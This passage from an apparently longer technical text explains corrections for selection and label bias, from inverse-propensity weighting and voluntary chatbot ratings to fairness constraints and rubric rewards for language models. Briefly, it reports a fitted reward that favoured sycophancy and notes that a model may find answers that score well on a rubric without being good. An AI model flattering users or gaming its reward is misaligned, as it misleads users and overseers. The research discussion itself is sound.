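The log then contains 540 fixes, 486 of them successful, and 120 redesigns, 48 of them successful. The logged success rate is 534/660, or 81%, while the true rate is (540 + 160)/1,000, or 70%. The log overstates the assistant's success rate because it records outcomes less often for the harder tasks.

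Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each recorded outcome by its propensity, the chance that the outcome of a case like it is recorded. The estimated number of successes is 486/0.9 + 48/0.3, or 700, which is the true number. Each recorded redesign counts as about 3.3 redesigns, itself and 2.3 whose outcomes went unrecorded. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, after the two who published it in 1952. The tax-audit estimates described earlier use the same calculation.

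In the notation used earlier, let e(X) = P(D = 1 | X) be the propensity for a case with file X. The estimated average over N cases is

(1/N) Σ DᵢYᵢ/e(Xᵢ),

where a case without an outcome contributes zero. For any given file, the expected contribution is

E[DY*/e(X) | X] = E[D | X] · E[Y* | X]/e(X) = E[Y* | X],

because E[D | X] is e(X). The weighted average is therefore right on average. To train a model this way, the developer multiplies each example's error by 1/e(X).

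The calculation has two conditions. First, every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome recorded, because if e(X) is zero, there are no outcomes to weight. A very small chance also causes problems, as in Banasik and Crook's work, where a few accepted applicants represented thousands of rejected ones.

Second, the file must contain every factor that affects both the recording and the outcome. The derivation needs this condition, known as missing at random, to split the average of DY* into two separate averages. The earlier loan officer broke it by using interviews to choose 50 of 100 applicants with identical files. The officer chose well, and 45 of the 50 repaid. The propensity is 0.5, so weighting gives an estimate of 45/0.5, or 90 repayers among the 100 applicants, when the true number is 70.

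Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a model that predicts the outcome. It starts with the model's prediction m(X) for every case and corrects it using the recorded outcomes, so each case contributes m(X) + D(Y − m(X))/e(X). Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 60% of the redesigns succeed. That means 240 successes among all 400 and 72 among the 120 recorded ones, which actually had 48. Dividing the shortfall of 24 by the propensity of 0.3 gives 80, and subtracting that from 240 gives the correct total of 160. If the model is right but the developer wrongly sets the propensity at 0.5, there is no shortfall, and the estimate is again 160. If both are wrong, so is the estimate, at 240 − 24/0.5 = 192. "Doubly robust" means only that one of the two, the model or the propensity, may be wrong. The method still requires outcomes that are missing at random, so it doesn't help with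 the loan officer's private information.

### Why weights can't repair voluntary ratings

User ratings usually break the second condition, because how people feel about an answer affects whether they rate it. Suppose a chatbot has 200 dissatisfied users and 800 satisfied ones. If 20% of the dissatisfied users and 5% of the satisfied users leave a rating, there will be 40 negative ratings and 40 positive ones. Half of the ratings are then negative, even though only 20% of users are dissatisfied.

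The developer can see that 8% of users responded. Dividing every rating by 0.08 gives 500 dissatisfied users and 500 satisfied ones, which preserves the misleading even split in the ratings. The correct propensities are 20% for negative ratings and 5% for positive ones, which give 40/0.2 = 200 dissatisfied users and 40/0.05 = 800 satisfied ones. But to calculate these propensities, the developer would have to know how many users were dissatisfied, which is the number it is trying to estimate.

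Knowing the ratio between the two response rates would be enough to correct the ratings. If dissatisfied users are k times as likely to respond as satisfied users, the true odds of dissatisfaction are the odds in the ratings divided by k. With equal numbers of positive and negative ratings, the dissatisfied share of all users is 1/(1 + k).

| Dissatisfied users' response rate, relative to satisfied users' | Dissatisfied share |
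|---|---|
| Same | 50% |
| Twice as high | 33% |
| Four times as high | 20% |
| Nine times as high | 10% |

All four rows fit the same 80 ratings perfectly. More ratings would make the 50% figure more precise without indicating which row is true.

### A Bayesian correction for user feedback

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to supply the missing ratio as a prior, a range of plausible values chosen before looking at the data. Their model is hierarchical, meaning it makes a separate estimate for each conversation topic but pulls the estimates for topics with few ratings towards the overall pattern.

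Each topic has two observed numbers, the count of ratings and the share that are positive, but the model has three unknowns: the share of good answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The prior narrows down the response rates. Under it, satisfied users respond around 7% of the time (typically 4% to 11%), and dissatisfied users are around 2.5 times as likely to respond (typically 1.4 to 4.6 times). The prior on the share of good answers is deliberately vague.

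To test the model, the researchers needed answers whose true quality was known. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt from 1 to 10, and counted scores of 7 or more as good. They grouped the prompts into 18 topics and dropped nearly half of the answers because their prompts fitted no topic, leaving 10,232 answers. About 62% of answers were good.

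They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated some of the answers. Satisfied users responded at a rate of 2% to 12%, depending on the topic. Dissatisfied users' rate was higher by a factor that also varied by topic, up to a set maximum. This table gives the error in the estimated share of good answers, in percentage points.

| Maximum factor for dissatisfied users | Plain average of ratings | Weighted by each topic's response rate | Bayesian model with the prior |
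|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting by topic works almost perfectly when only topic affects who responds. When dissatisfaction also affects who responds, it removes only about a third of the error. The Bayesian model does much better in those cases, but it does worse than a plain average when there is no such bias, because its prior builds one in. The abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points across these settings, but that range omits the two smaller errors in the table.

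The model's accuracy depends mostly on the prior. When the maximum factor was 10, four other Bayesian models without this prior missed the true value by 22 to 33 points. The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times at this setting, and the model's 95% interval contained the true value every time, but the intervals were typically about 40 points wide. A developer could use such an estimate to tell a good product from a terrible one, but not to detect a three-point improvement between versions.

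The simulation also favours the method because the prior is centred on a response rate of 7% for satisfied users, exactly the average rate in the simulator. Developers would have to find their own figure, and Morandi and Viswanathan suggest deriving it from the counts of positive and negative ratings by assuming that half of all answers are good. In the example with 1,000 users, 4% gave a positive rating and 4% a negative one. Doubling the first figure gives a response rate of 8% for satisfied users, and dividing the second by the first gives a factor of 1. The model's initial estimate would then be that dissatisfied users are no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, when they are four times as likely.

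The shortcut's response rates fit any set of counts exactly if half of the answers are good, not just the counts in the example, so the prior pulls the estimate towards 50%. The researchers argue that their prior is wide enough to accommodate a wrong guess about quality. That may hold for a product whose true quality is near 50%, but the experiments did not test the shortcut, because they used the fixed values of 7% and 2.5. A better source would be a small set of conversations whose quality people have judged independently, which the researchers recommend as a check on the result.

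### Learning from logged choices

Weighting is easier to justify when software chooses which outcome gets recorded. In Yuan's experiments with small language models, described earlier, the log included the exact probability of each choice, and 10% of choices were made uniformly at random, so each of the ten options had at least a 1% chance. The design therefore met both conditions for weighting.

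Yet giving more weight to rarely chosen options did not improve the trained models. It changed accuracy on the banking questions by about 0.1 points or less, compared with unweighted training on the same outcomes. Yuan expected this. Training minimised (r − p)², where p is the model's probability for the chosen option and r is 1 if that option was right and 0 otherwise. For any question and option, the best p is the true chance of being right, however often the starting model chose that option. Weights are essential for estimating an average over all cases, but a model that predicts each case separately needs them much less if it is flexible enough and the outcomes are missing at random.

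Keeping the failures mattered far more. It added 2.6 percentage points on the banking questions and 21.7 points on a second task, labelling the emotion in a message, though the second result comes from a single training run. The starting model chose wrongly 53% of the time on the emotion task, so a developer who kept only the successes would have discarded more than half of the log.

Discarding failures also made the model overconfident. On the banking questions, the model trained on successes alone assigned at least 95% probability to 92% of its answers, and about 6% of those were wrong. The model trained on both successes and failures assigned that much probability to only 74% of its answers, and 1.4% of those were wrong. Part of the advantage of including failures may be specific to this dataset. Each banking question included the option "other", which was never correct, and 27% of the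 recorded failures came from choosing it. A model trained on failures can easily learn to avoid that option.

Yuan also tested less reliable feedback by reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of the simulated outcomes at random. At 30%, the model trained on both successes and failures lost 4.1 points of accuracy. If training ran to the end, the model memorised the false outcomes and its accuracy fell to 73%, below the starting model's 85%. Yuan avoided this by stopping training when predictions of held-out logged outcomes were at their best. But random reversals are easier to handle than the errors of real users, who may, for example, accept wrong answers much more often than they reject right ones.

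### Filling in labels where experts agree

If experts always refuse a certain kind of case, there are no recorded outcomes to reweight. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) suggests using the experts' shared decision as the label for such cases.

Usually only one expert decides each case, so the researchers have to infer whether experts agree. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and look for cases it predicts with at least 95% confidence. They then estimate how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. If one or two experts drive the prediction, the apparent agreement may only reflect their habits, so the method ignores it. In the remaining high-confidence cases, the experts' decision becomes the training label. All other cases keep the recorded outcome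 as their label.

The researchers tested this on emergency-department records with 20 simulated experts. In the simulation, patients needed priority if they would be hospitalised, were over 65 or were in severe pain. A model trained only on hospitalisation scored an AUC of 0.80, and adding the experts' agreed decisions raised it to 0.86. This worked even when the experts were usually wrong about younger patients without pain, because their decisions about those patients were too inconsistent to be used as labels.

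Prejudice can do more harm to the method when all the experts share it. The method still scored 0.81 when every expert turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, because 80% is below the 95% threshold, but it scored 0.60 when every expert turned away all women, which is far worse than ignoring the experts.

The evidence from real decisions is mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline staff decide which calls to investigate with the help of a model that predicts whether the child will be placed outside the home. Using the staff's agreed decisions as labels made the model better at picking out calls where an investigator later confirmed the allegation or offered the family services, with little loss in predicting placement. However, the researchers could check only calls that staff had chosen to investigate. The test therefore supports the method for improving a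 narrow proxy label, but provides little evidence on whether the labels it filled in for uninvestigated calls were correct. In their 2018 study of the same hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues had found few confident refusals, so filling in labels for those calls barely changed the results.

De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the method also doesn't correct for factors missing from the file. If a hotline worker's decision depends on the caller's tone of voice, the model can't predict that decision from the file with 95% confidence, so the case never gets a filled-in label. The method therefore addresses the first condition for weighting but not the second.

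### Using several decision-makers, and settling for a range

Differences between decision-makers can help account for unrecorded factors, as in the earlier comparison of a strict and a lenient loan officer. Chen and colleagues use such comparisons to train a model. For each kind of applicant, they calculate the lowest and highest repayment rates consistent with every officer's records, then train the model to minimize its worst-case error within that range.

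For a yes-or-no prediction, the model should predict repayment if the repayment rate must lie between 60% and 85%. If the range is 30% to 90%, it should still lean towards repayment, because more of the range lies above 50%, but the case gets less weight in training. A case with a range of 40% to 60% gets no weight, because the range extends equally far above and below 50%.

They tested this on 10,459 home loans with known repayment, simulating ten officers whose approvals depended partly on a hidden factor. Weighting by the recorded facts did about as well as no correction. Training on the ranges did better, and its advantage grew as the hidden factor mattered more. It even beat the exact formula described earlier when that formula's assumption was true, probably because the formula divides one noisy estimate by another.

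A range can sometimes settle a decision without any assumption about why outcomes are missing. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and a scorecard would refuse them all, but staff approved 70 of them in the past, and 55 of those repaid. Even if the other 30 would all have defaulted, refusing everyone is wrong for 55 applicants and approving everyone is wrong for 45. Approving everyone is therefore more accurate, whatever the missing outcomes are. If staff had approved only 30 and 25 had repaid, either rule could be the more accurate one.

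*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* generalises this reasoning to two groups. The test assumes that every missing outcome would have proved the existing rule right, which is the hardest case for any rival. If a rival still does better, the paper shows how to construct a single new rule that, whatever the missing outcomes are, is more accurate for both groups and doesn't widen the gap in their approval rates. The proof requires each kind of case to have some recorded successes and some recorded failures, so it doesn't cover applicants whom everyone refuses. Replacing the range with a single estimate requires assuming that outcomes are missing at random. The results are theoretical so far, and the paper's authors are still developing applications.

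Without further assumptions, the 80 ratings from the 1,000 chatbot users show only that between 40 and 960 users (4% to 96%) are dissatisfied, which is almost useless. If the developer assumes that dissatisfied users are between 1.5 and 6 times as likely to respond as satisfied users, the range narrows to 14% to 40%. That range is still wide, but it shows how much the answer depends on the assumption.

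### What language models can log, and what they can't

A lender that wants to weight its loans usually has to estimate how likely its staff were to approve each one, but a language model's developer can record the exact probability of each choice the model made. The developer can then test a new version on an old log by multiplying each outcome by the new version's probability of taking the logged action and dividing by the old version's. Suppose that in unclear cases the old version asked a question 5% of the time and otherwise made an edit, and the new version would ask 50% of the time. Each logged question then counts ten times, and each logged edit counts 0.50/0.95, or about half.

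This works for a few actions but becomes unreliable for whole answers, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its words. Suppose each ratio averages 1 and typically differs from it by 10%, independently of the others. The average squared weight for an answer of T words is then 1.01ᵀ. Dividing the number of logged answers by this figure gives roughly the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative. Matching one equally weighted answer takes about seven logged answers at 200 words and about 21,000 at 1,000 words. A few answers dominate the estimate, so a different sample could give a completely different result.

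Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it. In some of Yuan's comparisons, a cap of 5 affected about 1% of the successes but 46% of the failures, because failures tended to come from options the starting model rarely chose. Unstable weights are another reason to record probabilities for broad actions instead of exact wording.

Even exact probabilities cover only half of the process. An outcome enters the log if the model takes an action and the user then responds, so its propensity is

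q(a | x) × s(x, a, Y*),

where q is the model's probability of taking action a on request x, and s is the chance that the user responds. The developer knows q. It doesn't know s, which can depend on how satisfied the user is. Dividing by q alone leaves the chatbot's ratings at 50% negative. Composer's broken tool calls are an extreme case, because Cursor discarded them all and so s was zero. No weight could have brought them back.

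Comparing two versions is easier than measuring either one. Suppose 20% of version A's users are dissatisfied and 25% of version B's are. If dissatisfied users are four times as likely to respond as satisfied ones in both cases, the ratings will be 50% negative for A and 57% for B, which puts the versions in the right order. But if B has a friendlier tone that makes its dissatisfied users only twice as likely to respond, its ratings will be 40% negative, and the worse version will look better. Randomly assigning users to versions doesn't prevent this, because the difference in response rates arises after assignment.

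The most direct way to learn about s is to ask people who didn't respond. Of the chatbot's 920 silent users, 160 (17%) are dissatisfied. If the developer contacted 100 of them at random and all answered, it would estimate total dissatisfaction at about 20%, give or take seven points, without a prior. If only half answered, it would again have to guess about the rest, but they would be far fewer than before.

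## Changing the label or the inputs

Weighting and exploration both assume that recorded outcomes are correct. If the records are wrong, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The developer can instead train on a different label, or keep the label and limit the information the model can use to predict it.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that predicted each patient's future health costs. Sick people cost more, but Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients.

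Suppose a year's care costs $2,000 per chronic illness for White patients and $1,600 for Black patients, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. Even if the cost predictions are perfectly accurate for both groups, a White patient qualifies with four illnesses, while a Black patient needs five.

Under the real algorithm, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate describes the size of the problem, not the result of retraining the algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues also showed that predicting a more direct measure of medical need improved both accuracy and equity, according to *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, by Michael Zanger-Tishler,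 Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel.

The switch was possible because the data covered patients' health as well as their bills. Courts have no separate record of who actually reoffended. A new label can also have some of the same flaws as the old one. A chronic illness usually enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so poor access to care can keep illness out of the record as well as reduce spending.

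### When leaving out a feature helps

Developers who can't replace a biased label may still be able to reduce the harm by giving the model fewer inputs, even though an extra input normally helps a model or does nothing.

In the earlier example of unequal arrest rates, three past arrests stood for about five offences at a 60% chance of arrest and about ten at 30%. Suppose two neighbourhoods have these rates, and one person in each has three past arrests. Suppose also that people drift towards an average of six offences over time, so that each person's future number is halfway between six and their past number.

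| | Past offences | Future offences | Future arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed neighbourhood | 5 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Lightly policed neighbourhood | 10 | 8 | 2.4 |

A model given each person's neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the person from the heavily policed area. A judge who reads that prediction as the risk of offending will rank the two people in the wrong order. A model given only their arrest records assigns them the same score, which is a smaller error.

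Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turned this into a general condition. Let Y be the recorded label, Y* the true outcome, Z the feature in question and X the model's other inputs. Leaving out Z reduces the average squared error on Y* if

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y*, Z | X) have opposite signs.

In other words, among people whose other inputs are the same, those with higher values of the feature tend to have higher recorded labels but lower true outcomes, or the reverse. Including the feature then moves the prediction in the wrong direction. This result applies to models whose predictions are linear in Z. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, more information helps, as the usual advice says.

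A developer can calculate the first covariance from the data, but not the second, which involves the unseen outcome. The researchers showed how much the second matters using 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. They kept the real rearrest records as the label and simulated future offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of offending in simulations where people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record. It made predictions worse when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

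The researchers used health data to test models against a recorded outcome. They worked with the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the private patient records, and trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. Both models still predicted cost rather than illness, but the smaller one had fewer inputs for predicting the part of cost that had little to do with illness.

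### Removing gender from admissions files

Text has no single column to delete, a problem Isley and colleagues faced in their experiment with 1,112 master's applications. The gap between the male and female versions of an application was −0.64 + 2b × 0.91, where b is the average bonus added to men's training scores and subtracted from women's.

The second term of that formula is the inherited bias. The model never sees who got the bonus, but it can estimate each applicant's gender from the text. If it puts the chance that an applicant is a man at π, the bonus it expects is

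bπ − b(1 − π) = b(2π − 1).

Switching an application from its female to its male version raises π by 0.91 on average, and so raises the predicted score by 2b × 0.91. If the inputs held no trace of gender, the switch would not change π, and the model would inherit none of the injected bias.

The text embeddings held nearly all of the information about gender. A model using them to predict applicants' gender had an AUC of 99.6%. With a second, open-source embedding model, the AUC was 98.2%, but the equivalent of the 0.91 was 0.67, so this model would pass on about a quarter less of the bias.

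Isley and colleagues examined three common ways to remove the gender information:

- **Redaction** replaces names, pronouns and similar cues with neutral text before making the embeddings. A model could still predict gender from the redacted files with an AUC of 81.3%, because men's and women's applications differ in subtler ways. The usual name-swapping test can't detect this, since both versions of an application become identical once redacted.
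- **Orthogonalisation** adjusts the embeddings so that they no longer correlate with gender. If it works completely, the model must admit men and women in proportion to their numbers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 40 places, and the 40 strongest applicants are 30 women and 10 men. The model will admit 20 of each, so ten stronger women lose their places to ten weaker men.
- **Marginalisation** averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This also guarantees a perfect result on the name-swapping test. But the original model's small gap against men seems to have made up for information missing from the embeddings, so removing it penalised women unfairly.

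The researchers' own method instead uses only information that admissions staff consider relevant. The researchers and staff wrote a rubric of 396 features, with 335 from transcripts, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and eight from résumés. A language model rated every application on each feature, and a simpler model learned to predict the altered admissions scores from those ratings.

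The rubric models' gap between male and female versions stayed close to zero however much bias the researchers injected. Gender was hard to predict from the rubric scores, with an AUC of 61.7%. Of the methods compared, the rubric models also chose the most gender-balanced classes and those with the highest original scores. Adding the embeddings back improved predictions of the altered scores but worsened predictions of the original ones, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result would suggest.

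The comparison on original scores favours the rubric, though, because the rubric came from the scoring guide the officers had used to give those scores. The researchers also looked for missing features whenever an early model disagreed sharply with the officers. For a more independent check, they injected bias into first-year grades in core quantitative courses instead of the officers' scores. The rubric models again picked students with higher real grades than the embedding models did, but this check covered only students who had enrolled.

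A rubric also can't correct a bias towards something it contains. When the researchers gave extra points to applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, the rubric models still showed no gap on the name-swapping test. But they learned to overvalue those majors. As the bonus grew, the quality of the class they chose fell, eventually below that of the class chosen by the embedding models.

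### Fairness constraints on a faulty label

Another common remedy requires the model to treat groups equally, without changing the label or inputs. *Equal opportunity*, for example, requires a lender to approve the same share of good payers in every group. The lender identifies good payers from its records, so faults in the records carry over into the constraint.

Suppose groups A and B each have 50 good payers, but the records wrongly list 20 of B's as bad. The lender approves 40 of the 50 recorded good payers in A and 24 of the 30 in B, which is 80% of each. If it also approves five of the 20 wrongly listed people, it has approved 29 of the 50 people in B who are actually good payers, or 58%.

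The constraint can also fail when every recorded label is correct but the lender has been stricter with one group. Suppose good payers' credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. The lender used to approve members of group A with scores above 20 and members of group B with scores above 60. It now sets cut-offs so that 75% of the good payers on record in each group would pass.

| | Group A | Group B |
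|---|---|---|
| Scores of good payers on record | 20 to 100 | 60 to 100 |
| New cut-off | 40 | 70 |
| Good payers on record who pass | 75% | 75% |
| All good payers who pass | 60% | 30% |

A single cut-off for everyone would have treated the good payers equally, so the fairness adjustment created the gap. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) calls the unfairness that remains after such an adjustment "residual unfairness". The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this unfairness harms the same group as the earlier decisions did.

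They illustrated this with New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict who was carrying an illegal weapon, then adjusted it so that, among the people police had stopped, it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and precinct. In that population, the model would target 11% of innocent White people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of White Hispanic people. These estimates assume that the people police stopped resembled everyone else of the same race in the same precinct.

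Reweighting can also repair the constraint if outcomes are missing at random and the lender has kept the files of everyone who applied. It can't repair the first example, where the recorded labels are wrong. For repeated decisions, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise proves that naive solutions don't guarantee fairness. It proposes estimating the hidden part of the unfairness with a model that predicts the missing labels. In partly simulated settings, this method gave results close to those of an agent with access to every label.

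Simulations can compare remedies, but which one looks best depends on the measure used. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulated loan decisions in 16 scenarios. In 12 of them, the lender raised one group's qualification scores by 40% to 60% and cut the other's by the same percentage. For models trained on all the data at once, requiring equal approval rates gave the best fairness score in all 16 scenarios, ahead of reweighting the training data. Requiring equal error rates gave the best predictive performance in 14.

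The fairness score included the gap in approval rates, so it favoured methods that equalise those rates. The performance score appears to compare predictions with the lender's biased decisions, so a model that completely undid the bias would have looked less accurate. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which remedy would have chosen the best borrowers.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reprints a 2023 simulation that varied the type of bias. Adjusting decisions separately for each group after training worked for several types, but generally not when the label was wrong. In a lending scenario with misrecorded repayment, the only two remedies that worked were leaving group membership out of the inputs and requiring equal approval rates. Both could work because the simulated groups actually repaid at the same rate.

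In a college-admissions scenario, the labels were right but test scores understated one group's ability. Leaving out group membership made the model less accurate and less fair, because it could no longer correct for the faulty scores. A developer therefore needs to know whether the label or the inputs are faulty before deciding to leave out group membership.

Requiring equal approval rates avoids the faulty label because the rates can be calculated without knowing who repaid. But if the groups do differ, the requirement causes the same problem as orthogonalisation. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) used no fairness constraints. In its simulation, a decision rule that also took account of outcomes the decisions had prevented gave fairer results as label bias increased. The rule earned less profit without label bias, but this disadvantage soon disappeared as bias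 was introduced.

### Choosing a reward for a language model

A language model reads raw text, so its developer can rarely hide a user's gender or expertise from it. The admissions study suggests that redacting prompts would leave many clues behind, and redaction could also remove details the model needs to answer well. The developer has more control over the reward than over what a prompt reveals about the user.

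**Later or costlier outcomes** are the closest equivalent to replacing cost with illness as the label. An advertiser could reward purchases instead of clicks, and a coding company could reward edits that still work after a month. The main difficulty is getting enough data. If 3% of views lead to a click and 2% of clicks lead to a purchase, an ad needs 2,000 views to get 60 clicks but 100,000 to get 60 purchases. Later outcomes are also missing more often, because users abandon projects or leave.

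There is little evidence that rewards based on later outcomes work better for language models. In its 2025 ad test, Meta trained on clicks and didn't report purchases. Cursor's 2026 tests measured whether edits persisted in users' code, but the published results don't compare that reward with one based on whether users accepted the edits. Moving to a later outcome is still sensible when it is closer to what the developer wants and arrives often enough.

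If it doesn't, the developer could use a small sample of harder-to-measure outcomes to correct the easily measured reward, but the correction must distinguish between answers to the same request. Suppose expert reviewers find that users keep too many faulty spreadsheet scripts. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every spreadsheet script won't teach the model to write better ones, because good and bad scripts lose the same amount. Corrections by group are more useful to a lender, since they can change which applicants it approves.

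**Rubric rewards** replace a single verdict with separate scores for many kinds of behaviour. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, into 329 items and used 89 of them. A language model scored each answer on every item, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers fitted the weights to rankings of answers.

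The researchers tested label bias with a task in which a model recommends either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. Each label recorded which of the two recommendations was preferred. The researchers changed a growing share of the labels to favour the stereotypical job for the person's apparent gender. They then fitted rubric rewards and ordinary neural reward models, which score the text directly. They used each reward to select answers from a fixed pool and fine-tuned language models on those answers.

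As the labels became more biased, the share of stereotypical recommendations rose substantially with neural rewards but changed little with rubric rewards. The bias from neural rewards also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. The rubric has an item for whether a recommendation changes with a person's gender, but it doesn't record which gender benefits. A weight on that item can therefore discourage unequal treatment but can't directly reward a stereotype.

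The comparison wasn't quite even. The researchers trained the neural rewards only on 400 preferences from the altered job task, but fitted the rubric weights to 200 such preferences and about 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks, which may have diluted the bias. They also ran each training setting only once. Even so, the result held for all three language models they tested and agrees with the admissions study, which has three of the same authors.

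The labels in this experiment came from language models ranking answers, so we don't yet know how well the method works with clicks, ratings or kept edits. The fixed pool of answers also made the task easier. In reinforcement learning, a model writes new answers and may find some that score well on the rubric without being good.

**Combined rewards** add a correction to an existing reward. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted rubric weights to rankings by Google's Gemma 3, the weight on sycophancy came out positive, although the constitution that guided the rankings discourages it. The fault was visible because sycophancy had its own item. They corrected it with

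r′ = r₀ − βσ(s + p),

where r₀ is the original reward, β sets the strength of the penalty and σ puts it on the same scale as r₀. The score s measures how far an answer bends towards what the user wants to hear, and p how far it bends the other way. Without p, the model might earn a better reward by disagreeing for the sake of it. To measure s and p, a grader compared the answer with a fresh one to the same request without the user's opinion.

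A model rated the same text differently depending on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced this difference for arguments as well as for the poems and mathematical solutions used in training. Some difference remained, partly because of grading errors.

Changing one weight can have side effects. Increasing the reward for helpfulness also made answers to dangerous requests more harmful and shifted some models' political answers to the left. Adding more signals doesn't necessarily cancel a bias. If user ratings of flattering answers are 0.5 points too high and a language-model judge's scores are 0.3 too high, their average is still 0.4 too high. To correct the bias, the extra signal has to measure the missing quality, as the sycophancy score did.

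### Whose judgement a rubric contains

The people who write a rubric decide what counts before anyone fits its weights. If admissions staff value unpaid internships, for example, they may add an item that favours applicants who could afford to work for free. The name-swapping test wouldn't detect this, because the internship is the same whatever the applicant's name. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on which qualities admissions should reward, or on how much leadership experience should matter.

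When a team revises its rubric, adding features until the model agrees with experienced officers works well if the officers are right, but if they share a prejudice, the team may add features that reproduce it. It would be safer to check disagreements between the model and the officers against a later outcome, or to ask people outside the institution to review them.

In the constitution experiment, Anthropic wrote the principles, and one of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, drafted the items. The researchers also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours couldn't have negative weights and undesirable ones couldn't have positive weights. This prevents biased labels from giving an undesirable behaviour a positive weight, but someone still has to decide which behaviours are undesirable. The researchers exempted the two items on liberal and conservative arguments, so the labels determined the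 sign of both weights.

Leaving an item out of a rubric is also a choice. A rubric that ignores group membership can protect job applicants from unequal treatment, but in some medical settings group membership helps predict risk, and leaving it out could lead to worse care. If a language model's reward has no item for a behaviour, the developer doesn't directly control that behaviour, and training may encourage it if it happens to accompany high scores on other items.
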